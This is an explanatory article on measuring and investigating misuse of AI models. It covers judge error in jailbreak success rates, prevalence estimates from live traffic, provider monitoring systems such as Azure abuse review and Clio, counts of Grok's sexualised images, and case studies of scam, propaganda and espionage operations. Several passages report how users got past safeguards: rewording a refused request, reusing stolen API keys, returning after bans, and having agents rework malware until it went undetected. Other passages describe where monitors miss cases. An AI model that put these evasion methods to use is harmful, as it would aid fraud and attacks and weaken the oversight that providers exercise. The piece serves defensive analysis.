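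The trials must also be independent and representative. Three hundred rewordings of the widow request are closer to one trial than to 300, since a model that has learned to refuse one will probably refuse the others. And if a model passes 300 tests on romance scams, that gives no upper bound on its failure rate with forged invoices. OpenAI similarly warns that seeing no failures in some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests does not establish how the model will behave in other settings.

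Chance also affects comparisons. OpenAI reports that the new voice model's fall from 0.88 to 0.82 on emotional reliance was not statistically significant, which means chance could plausibly have produced a difference of this size. The decline may still be real. With 100 cases for each model, for example, the test would often miss a real decline of six points.

The opposite mistake, a false alarm, becomes more likely when a developer makes many comparisons at once. For its forecast of GPT-5.6's everyday failures, OpenAI accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm in each category and didn't adjust for the number of categories. On average, one in ten categories with no real change would therefore appear to have changed. Wan and colleagues did make this kind of adjustment. The difference that the HarmBench classifier found between the two Llama models was then no longer significant. The difference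 that OpenAI Moderation found was still significant, but a biased judge can also produce a significant difference.

### When a rate is useful

Some attacks differ so much in success rate that the choice of judge doesn't change which one ranks higher. Wan and colleagues also tried an attack that alters the model's internal workings to suppress refusals. Its success rate was between 58 and 91 percentage points higher than GCG's, depending on which of the eight judges was used.

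Smaller differences can be informative when a developer repeats a test on one system and changes only the thing it wants to study. Suppose the true success rate is *a*₁ before a fix and *a*₂ after it, and the judge's error rates stay the same. Subtracting one expected ASR from the other gives:

change in ASR = (TPR − FPR) × (*a*₂ − *a*₁)

The false alarms that inflated both results largely cancel out in the difference between them. As long as the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, the ASR should move in the same direction as the true rate, but by less. With the chat service's judge, a fall in the ASR from 12% to 8% means the true rate fell by about 4.7 points.

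Using the same requests both times also makes it easier to detect a real change. Suppose 36 of the 300 requests succeeded before the fix and 24 after it. If these were two separate samples, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. With the same requests, staff can compare the two results for each one and may find that the fix stopped 18 attacks and let 6 new ones through. If the fix had no effect, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

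SecureBio's test shows how such a comparison can help before a release. After SecureBio reported that the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused the screening requests, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every one. This is strong evidence of a change on this task, though the exact rate might differ on another set of requests. Repeated tests can also show that a new model has got worse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw declines in resistance to jailbreaks while testing these two models and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

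Keeping everything else constant is hard because a fix may change the style of the model's answers, and with it the judge's error rates. For example, if the old model refused in one sentence and the new one explains at length why a scam is harmful, a judge that reacts to certain words may flag more of the new answers. Staff should therefore label a fresh sample after the fix. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that a test stops being valid once its contents enter the training data.

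## Estimating abuse in live traffic

Success rates on test requests don't measure how many people misuse a model. For that, staff at the invented chat service have to use live traffic to estimate the prevalence of romance scams, which is the share of real conversations or accounts that involve them. They can start with the systems they already use to detect misuse.

### How Azure's abuse monitoring works

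Microsoft monitors use of the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. Classifiers first check prompts and answers for harmful content, in both text and images, and rate its severity. Software then looks for patterns in each customer's use over time. According to Microsoft, a customer gets a higher score for large amounts of severe content or for signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts.

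Microsoft may then select a sample of the flagged prompts and answers, which a language model reviews by default. If the model's confidence is too low or the model isn't available, employees may read the text. They can open only material that the system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval and a secure workstation.

If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem. Customers who fail to fix it, or whose abuse is severe or repeated, may lose access.

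Microsoft designed this process to find customers who repeatedly misuse the service, not to measure how common misuse is. A scammer who sends one request a week might never score high enough for a review. Many customers are firms with thousands of users of their own, so ten suspended customers could involve ten scammers or several thousand.

The records can still help with an estimate. If reviewers check 100 randomly chosen flags and confirm 30, then about 30% of all the flags are probably correct. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who start with the highest scores will confirm a larger share.

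### Tracing requests to one end user

To count users, a provider needs to know which requests come from the same person, even when that person uses another firm's application. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that firms attach a safety identifier to each request. This string stays the same across all of a user's requests. Firms calculate it by applying a hash function to a username or email address, and OpenAI can't easily turn the result back into the original.

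Identifiers also let OpenAI act against one user without punishing others. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a firm's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the firm's access to the model. When a firm sends identifiers, OpenAI can instead delay one user's answers while it runs more checks, or block that user's identifier. It currently does this for suspicious biological or chemical activity. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar process for possible cyberattacks, in which a firm that hasn't sent identifiers may temporarily lose all access.

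Anthropic and Meta also accept safety identifiers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how to send them through Vercel's gateway, which passes requests to different companies' models.

Counts based on identifiers are still incomplete, because OpenAI doesn't require firms to send the identifiers. The same person can also be counted more than once, since a scammer who opens five accounts in one application will usually have five identifiers.

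### Why most flagged conversations are innocent

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the chat service's 10 million daily conversations is a romance scam. The service's classifier has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A second reviewer, who may be a person or a model, then checks everything the classifier flags, with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If the two make their mistakes independently, an average day looks like this:

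| Stage | Scams | Harmless conversations | Total | Share that are scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 9,999 | about 10,900 | 8.3% |
| Confirmed by the second review | 855 | 100 | about 955 | 90% |

The classifier correctly labels 99.9% of the harmless conversations, but there are so many of them that its false alarms outnumber the scams it catches by 11 to 1. If the service published its count of flagged conversations as its count of scams, it would overstate the number of scams almost elevenfold.

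The formula that corrects a success rate for a judge's mistakes can also be used to correct the count, but when misuse is this rare, the result depends too heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate were actually 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the same 10,900 flags would mean about 2,100 scams a day instead of 1,000. Staff would have to label nearly 400,000 harmless conversations to measure the false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points.

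The second review makes the count much more accurate, but only if its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Two language models could easily both mistake a long-distance couple's messages about love and the price of a plane ticket for a scam. If the second reviewer wrongly confirmed 10% of the classifier's false alarms, the final list would contain about 1,000 harmless conversations and 855 scams.

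### Counting the scams that nobody flagged

In this example the classifier misses 100 scams a day, but staff at a real service wouldn't know that. If they read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and found no scams, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of scams among unflagged conversations would be about 3 in 10,000. With nearly 10 million unflagged conversations a day, the classifier could still be missing up to about 3,000 scams daily at that limit.

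The total could therefore be anywhere between about 900 and 3,900 a day, and the classifier could be catching 90% of the scams or only 23%. The sample can hardly distinguish these cases, because if the classifier misses 100 scams a day, a sample of 10,000 will contain none of them about nine times out of ten. To lower the upper limit on missed scams to 100 a day, staff would have to read about 300,000 unflagged conversations without finding a scam.

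Staff could instead ignore the flags and draw one large random sample from all traffic. OpenAI has used about 200,000 or more conversations per model to estimate how often its models behave badly in real use. At the chat service, a sample of that size would contain about 20 scams. If staff found 20, the 95% interval would be about 600 to 1,500 scams a day. That range is useful, but a person or an automated system would have to recognise the 20 scams among 200,000 conversations.

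Another option is to have a stronger model search all the traffic. Anthropic did this after discovering that a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and record-keeping for harmful biological content in contractors' chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

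A complete search avoids the problem of small samples, but it can still miss cases. The result is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5 recognises disguised harmful biology. Staff can test this by hiding known examples in the traffic and checking how many the model finds, although their examples may be easier to spot than those of someone trying to avoid detection.

### Looking for misuse that nobody has named

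*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic system for finding kinds of misuse that no classifier was built to detect, without having staff read ordinary chats. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Analysts see the groups and can sort them, for example by how often Claude refused.

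Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the right category in a test where the researchers knew the topics. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, summarising all of the chat service's traffic would cost about $4,900 a day.

Clio helped uncover misuse that wasn't visible in any single conversation. Many accounts were requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam. Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers for errors, comparing how often they flagged each group of conversations with how concerning a model rated it. The classifiers wrongly flagged CVs, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit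 text.

Clio is much less useful for rare misuse, because it only finds patterns that recur across many conversations. A random sample of 100,000 conversations from the chat service would contain about ten romance scams, and these would probably be scattered among much larger groups of love letters and writing advice. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio can't prove a kind of misuse is absent.

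Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and has begun to let outsiders use it. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each wrote their own questions, which Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations per team from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The teams received only summaries and counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company shared most of the groups that described misuse but removed details of how users got around its safeguards.

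The appendix also warns against treating these groups as measurements of harm. If researchers ask Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, it will report one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic therefore advises them to allow "nothing notable" as an answer, or to select suspicious conversations with a separate classifier first. Even then, Claude's descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, partly because Anthropic's instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly.

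### Messages, conversations, accounts and victims

A provider's estimate of the misuse rate also depends on which conversations it counts. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people publicly on the social network X. They confirmed 1,526 conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced it. These made up 3.05% of the conversations they could analyse in which Grok made an image, but about 0.07% of all the Grok conversations they collected.

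The people who made these requests were 4.2% of all users who asked for images. Most of them appeared only once in the data, but 170 repeat users were responsible for 56.2% of the cases. If X had blocked those 170 people beforehand, abusive conversations would have fallen by more than half, but abusive users by only a fifth.

A rate per message is usually lower than a rate per user, because even someone who misuses a model sends plenty of ordinary messages. OpenAI's figures on suicide show this pattern, though they concern users in distress, not misuse. Cyber Daily reports that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Part of the gap may come from the different definitions.

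The share of accounts used for abuse depends on the length of the period measured. Suppose scammers at the chat service use 200 accounts a day and replace all of them every night, while most honest users keep the same account. If 4 million accounts are active on an average day and 8 million in an average week, scam accounts make up 0.005% of the daily total but 0.018% of the weekly total.

Victims are the most important unit and the hardest for a provider to count. One scammer might hold 50 conversations with the model about a single widow, while another uses one conversation to write a letter and sends it to 1,000 people. Message or conversation counts are therefore best for planning how much staff will have to review, and account counts for judging how many people a ban would affect. Neither can replace reports from victims, banks and the police.

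### What the provider can't see

Some customers handle medical records or other confidential material and don't want the provider to keep it. Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of storage and human review, although a model may still check their requests as they arrive. OpenAI blocks individual suspicious cybersecurity requests from customers with a zero-data-retention agreement. A provider can count the flags on such traffic, but staff can't read the conversations later to see how many were wrong. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review.

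Misuse can also be spread over several companies' models. A scammer might get a dating profile from one, love letters from another and a forged hospital bill from a third. Each provider sees a request that could easily be innocent. Tamkin and colleagues list this as a basic limit of Clio, along with not being able to observe what people do with an answer after they leave the chat.

Developers have no records of how people use downloaded models, so a falling rate of abuse is hard to interpret. If romance scams on the chat service fell from 1,000 conversations a day to 500, the service might have discouraged the scammers, or they might have moved to a downloaded model and be cheating as many people as before.

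### Outside estimates of Grok's sexualised images

Outsiders can rarely check a company's figures because most chats are private. Grok is an exception because it posts many of its answers publicly on X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to edit photos of women and children to show them undressed or in bikinis, and several groups tried to count the resulting images.

Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined images for the research organisation AI Forensics. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported the New York Times's own estimate and another from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation. These three estimates cover the first wave, and Fontana and colleagues collected their data some weeks later:

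| Estimate | Period | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| New York Times | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
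| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | A user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person, and Grok made it | 3% |

The Center's sample was random and large enough that chance has little effect on its main result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualized, which the Center scaled up to about 3 million of the 4.6 million images that Grok made. The sampling error is only about 30,000 in either direction. The Center's estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images of children is less precise because it depends on 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of 19,000 to 28,000.

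The definition is a bigger problem than the sampling. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center didn't look at the prompts. The Center's figure therefore combines altered photos of real people with images that Grok invented from a description. It would also include images of people who asked to see themselves in a swimsuit, so the number of sexualised images made without a real person's consent must be lower than the estimated 3 million.

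All three early estimates also depend on AI models to classify the images. Bouchaud's manual check of 100 images confirmed the model's percentages, but a sample that small can easily be off by ten percentage points. The Times reviewed a selection by hand and called its estimate conservative.

Estimates also depend on when traffic is sampled. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports one researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January. We can't infer much about the rest of the month from one day's rate during a surge like this.

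The table's 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they don't show that sexualised images declined. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) offers a better comparison. It found that the share of images with people in minimal clothing had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, after X began restricting the feature. This is fairly good evidence that the restrictions reduced such images on X. However, Grok's own app and website could still produce more explicit images, and outsiders can't count those because they are private.

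Fontana and colleagues came closest to measuring misuse. After X refused their request for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, they set up ten accounts that visited Grok's page of replies at random times and collected about 20 recent conversations on each visit. With this method, a conversation from a quiet hour is more likely to be selected than one from a busy hour. If abuse is more common when X is busy, the estimate is too low.

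An open-weight model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations. One person read all the flagged ones and confirmed 1,526. In 57 of the confirmed ones, users said that they were the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the confirmed share of all conversations from 3.05% to 2.94%.

The range of 2.94% to 3.05% doesn't account for cases that Qwen3.5 missed. To check for these, three of the researchers labelled 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations. They report that the model found about 98% of the real cases in this sample, which is consistent with one miss among the 100 unflagged conversations. But unflagged conversations made up only half of this sample, compared with 95% of the full data. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were misses, there would be about 470 more cases, the prevalence would be about 4%, and the model would have caught only about three-quarters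 of the cases. One miss is too little evidence for a firm correction, since the true number of misses could be anywhere from about a dozen to more than 2,000. The 3% is better read as a rough minimum for public requests after the restrictions, although the single reviewer may also have confirmed some cases wrongly.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and many would be upset to learn that a stranger had read these conversations. In the romance-scam example, employees who checked every flag themselves would read about 10,000 innocent conversations a day, many of them love letters, to find 900 scams. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that someone could misuse a tool like Clio in ways that interfere with civil liberties, and that users may find its mere existence invasive.

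Providers respond to privacy concerns partly by reducing how much people read. If a model did the second review at the chat service and employees read only what it confirmed, employees would see about 100 innocent conversations a day instead of 10,000. Microsoft says it doesn't store the text its models review or use it for training. These measures address the worry about curious employees, but not the objection of someone who doesn't want any automatic system to judge their private messages.

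Safety identifiers don't hide names perfectly. Unless the firm adds a secret value to each email address before hashing it, anyone with a list of addresses can run them through the same hash function and look for matches. An identifier also has to link one person's requests to be useful, and a long enough series of requests may reveal who that person is.

Anthropic promises that employees who use Clio for research have no access to raw conversations and see only broad patterns. The system drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model then removes descriptions that contain private information. An audit of a run on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final results. But because Clio produces free text, Tamkin and colleagues could not easily guarantee privacy mathematically, and they acknowledge that several protections might fail on the same conversation.

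Other researchers have tested these protections by attacking them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from summaries like Clio's. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the groups that Anthropic planned to publish in August 2026. The team identified no one but linked one group to a popular open-source project. This is encouraging evidence about those groups, which Anthropic's staff had already checked by hand.

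Clio's privacy protections are weaker when Anthropic uses it to look for misuse. Anthropic switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts and read flagged conversations. It could hardly enforce its rules without this access, because summaries that hide every user's identity would also hide the identities of scammers. Anthropic limits who has this access and doesn't ban anyone on the basis of a Clio group alone.

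Stronger privacy protection can make published data less informative about misuse. After the Imperial College test, Anthropic decided to substantially raise the minimum number of users in each group for future studies. That will make people harder to identify, but it will also remove some of the rarer kinds of misuse from the data outside researchers receive.

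## Investigating accounts and organised operations

Flagging a scam conversation identifies only one account. The person behind it may have a dozen others or work in an office with hundreds of staff, so closing one account would hardly disrupt the scam. Large providers therefore employ investigators to find the rest of the operation.

### From one account to a network

Suppose the invented chat service flags an account that has written love letters to 40 different people. An investigator reads the flagged conversations, then searches for accounts that share something unusual with this one, such as a payment card, a network address or a long set of instructions copied word for word. The investigator also searches the internet for the letters and the fake profiles that go with them.

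Some investigations start with a tip from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a pro-Russian propaganda operation in Africa that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan network posing as ordinary citizens, one of the operations Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found the network after OpenAI warned it about people who kept returning to ChatGPT.

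Shared equipment can reveal connections that operators try to hide. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news sites to a French advertising agency, partly because the sites all ran on the same hosting setup.

A connection doesn't prove that an account was misused. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team that was writing software for attack drones, but eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Another account, used to draft a research proposal on poxviruses, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

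An AI company may see an operation before a social network does, because people use its model to plan and write material before they post it. Once the material is online, Anthropic's investigators rely on public posts, press reports and data from other companies.

### Working out who is responsible

A company can ban an account without knowing who runs it. Attribution, the judgement about who is behind an operation, helps the company recognise the same group later and tell governments which groups to worry about.

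Language and working hours are common clues to where users are. OpenAI investigated users who claimed to work for a Hong Kong consulting firm and wrote to American officials to offer them paid work. They were mostly active during Chinese business hours and wrote in the simplified characters used in mainland China rather than the traditional characters usually used in Hong Kong. These details are reasonable evidence of where the users were, but they also fit hundreds of millions of other people.

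An email address is much more specific. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or other access. The activity also overlapped with that of groups two security companies were already tracking. This is stronger evidence, although criminals can steal or buy an email address.

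Some users say who they are. Anthropic found Iranian propagandists who hid their location with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs) but repeatedly named their employers in conversation. Users can lie or boast, so Anthropic also checked public sources and the official branding on the propagandists' documents.

Investigators tend to be less confident when they make more specific claims about who is behind an account. Anthropic judged that someone who used Claude to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was working in line with the Chinese government's interests. It had low confidence that this person was a contractor for state security rather than an employee. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts whose users wrote in Chinese, connected through VPNs and used the vocabulary of China's police. OpenAI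 concluded that the users were probably in China but couldn't establish which institution they worked for. It also found that one account had posted the same images as an earlier operation, but said this wasn't enough to prove a connection.

Outsiders can rarely check such judgements, because companies publish their conclusions and some of the evidence but not the full conversations. Investigators also used to treat a technically advanced attack as a sign of a well-funded group, but AI has made that sign less reliable. Anthropic now finds individuals running attacks that once took a skilled team.

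### Warnings and repairs

After a developer bans an account, others may also need to act. When suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, used Claude to break into companies, Anthropic contacted victims, governments and industry partners. In a case involving fake dating apps, it gave Apple and Google details that could help them identify the publishers, and told other AI companies how the operators were using their models.

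Investigators also learn where safeguards failed. In one case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese officials on suppressing unrest, but the user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police "control". Anthropic is using such failures to develop new safeguards and train its models. It has also introduced classifiers that detect work on weapons and powerful explosives.

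### A fake dating agency in Cambodia

A romance scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait" very likely operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating and escort service. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to the messaging service Telegram.

There, human staff and automated replies continued the conversation. A "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed each victim to pay for a series of "tasks", each more expensive than the last. ChatGPT also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and wrote daily reports that gave the scammers' estimate of how much they could still take from each victim. Once a victim had paid as much as possible, the staff blocked him.

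OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. In its report on the case, it doesn't explain how it found them or name a safeguard it changed as a result. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify this, and scam workers may exaggerate their results to please their bosses.

Scammers in Cambodia continued to use ChatGPT. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts used for romance and investment fraud in Poipet and blocked new registrations.

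### An espionage campaign run through Claude

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's label for a Russian-speaking espionage operation whose activity matches public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that supply drone technology.

Claude researched the targets, set up deceptive emails and websites, ran commands inside victims' systems and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also tested the group's malware against security products, altering it until it went undetected. People chose the targets and stepped in mainly to revise the agents' instructions.

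Defenders used to gain time whenever they learned to recognise an attacker's software, because someone then had to rewrite it. Anthropic warns that a capable group could now, at least in theory, rewrite its software faster than defenders can respond. The group in this case copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa.

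Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered the group. It says that in its cyber cases in general, it stopped the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and companies where appropriate. It also published technical traces of the group so that other organisations could search their own systems for them.

### A radio station in Bangui

A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The user was producing material for a local radio station that, according to the project, Wagner had founded and paid for.

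The user supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that praised Russia, attacked France and read like the work of local journalists. Claude also drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and scored the staff's articles to help decide whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user kept the criteria but gave them neutral names. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. The user then attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

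Anthropic removed the account and the organisation behind it, and built automated detection for similar behaviour. It rated the operation's reach at four on a six-point scale, because the station broadcast the material every day and local news outlets carried it. The Kenyan network, which had no such outlet and posted on only one social media platform, scored one.

### The 832 banned accounts

Companies choose cases like these because they are unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of cyber misuse, based on 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic investigated and banned more accounts, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify.

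They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations. The table gives the share of accounts that used Claude for some of the main purposes:

| Purpose | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing attack tools, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
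| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, and far fewer used Claude to move through a network they had entered. About 80% of the accounts misused the programming agent Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. They added points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. They chose not to multiply the points because a zero in one category would make the whole score zero, even for someone who had built working malicious software but had no known victim.

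The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. The 54 accounts that moved through victims' networks scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But the scoring appears to give extra weight to such activities, which may explain part of the difference. Users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of their score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

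These figures cover only the misusers who were caught, who may differ a lot from the rest. Suppose 1,000 people misuse Claude in ordinary chats and another 1,000 misuse Claude Code. If Anthropic catches and can classify 10% of the first group and 40% of the second, Claude Code users will make up 400 of the 500 people in its sample, or 80%, although they are only half of all misusers. Such a bias is plausible because an agent that runs commands leaves a more detailed record than a short chat.

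The rise in risk scores has the same weakness. A gap of almost 23 percentage points is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but Anthropic may have become better at catching the most dangerous users. Guru and colleagues accept that this may have contributed. The analysis also treats each account as a separate actor, but Anthropic caught one operator in Bangladesh making fake news who had used 29 accounts.

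### Speed, scale and depth

Investigators also want to know how much more harm people did with the model than they could have done without it, which is called uplift. Anthropic considers how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

As an example of speed, it describes an intruder who went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. As an example of scale, it describes one French-speaking activist who tracked 42 targets, including political parties and news outlets, and broke into at least 14 of them. Depth seems to mean how far an attacker gets into a system or a subject. GTG-20006, for instance, stole a drone maker's software and also spent several days working out the product's design and suppliers.

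Nobody repeated these attacks without Claude, so estimating its uplift means judging what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's investigators often compare an operation with the staff and skills it would have needed a year or so earlier. They don't always conclude that Claude made a large difference. A researcher planning risky experiments on bird flu got only limited help because Anthropic's classifiers had restricted the work to the company's weakest models. A group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software, but its test rocket appears to have failed.

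People who can't get help from one model may carry out their plans without it. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead despite the refusal.

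Using a model to produce more material doesn't necessarily give an operation more influence either, because the model doesn't supply an audience. In another of OpenAI's cases, one prompt produced seven posts for the social network X, and investigators found six of them online. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. Another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57 views.

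### Old methods or new automation

OpenAI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how much AI has changed these operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that people repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of designing new ones around it. Anthropic reports that AI directed or carried out most of the cyber operations it described in September 2026.

AI agents improved a great deal between these reports, but that explains only part of the difference. Anthropic had already described a largely autonomous espionage campaign in November 2025, a month after OpenAI's report. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI was still finding AI used alongside traditional tactics in October 2026. One Russian operation had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, and much of its published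 work seems to have come from local employees who didn't know whom they were working for.

The choice of cases matters more. OpenAI's 2026 reports are mainly about scams and propaganda, while Anthropic's strongest evidence of automation comes from hacking, where an agent can run commands and immediately check whether they worked. In several of Anthropic's propaganda cases, people already ran the operation and used Claude as extra help with writing or editing. Anthropic also says it picked its most notable and novel cases, and Guru and colleagues' figures suggest that most of the users it caught in cyber misuse weren't using Claude for the later stages of an attack.

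Scams can be highly automated too. The fake dating apps ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Real people handled what Claude couldn't do, such as video calls.

The companies are also partly describing different things, since OpenAI's finding is about whether the method is new and Anthropic's is about who does the work. GTG-20006 used familiar methods such as deceptive emails and stolen passwords, but left much of the labour to agents. Anthropic says that none of its cyber cases depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither should be taken as a description of misuse in general.

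### Coming back after a ban

Banned users often return. In May 2026, Anthropic closed the accounts behind a service that gave virus researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using new identities and had changed the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

Larger organisations can keep accounts in reserve. Anthropic accuses people working for the Chinese company Alibaba of using Claude's answers to train Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the group quickly moved to another. Anthropic therefore looks for a group's habits as well as its known accounts, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity.

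Some intruders steal API keys, the secret codes that identify paying customers, instead of opening their own accounts. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners. A thief gets free computing, hides behind the customer's identity, and can also sell the key. Closing the account would punish the customer, so the provider needs to cancel the key and help the customer find out how it leaked. Anthropic says that the keys in these cases came from customers' systems, not its own.

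A ban also can't undo what a user has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance system designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the system ran on local computers with a different model and kept working.

### When to call the police

A developer can ban an account without warning anyone that its user may be planning violence. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after its systems detected signs of possible violent intent. Staff considered referring the user to the police but decided against it, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

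On 10 February 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to a secondary school, where she killed five children and a teacher before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW. Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) that about 25 other people were injured.

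OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). It then found a second account that the shooter had used to evade the ban, but only after police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

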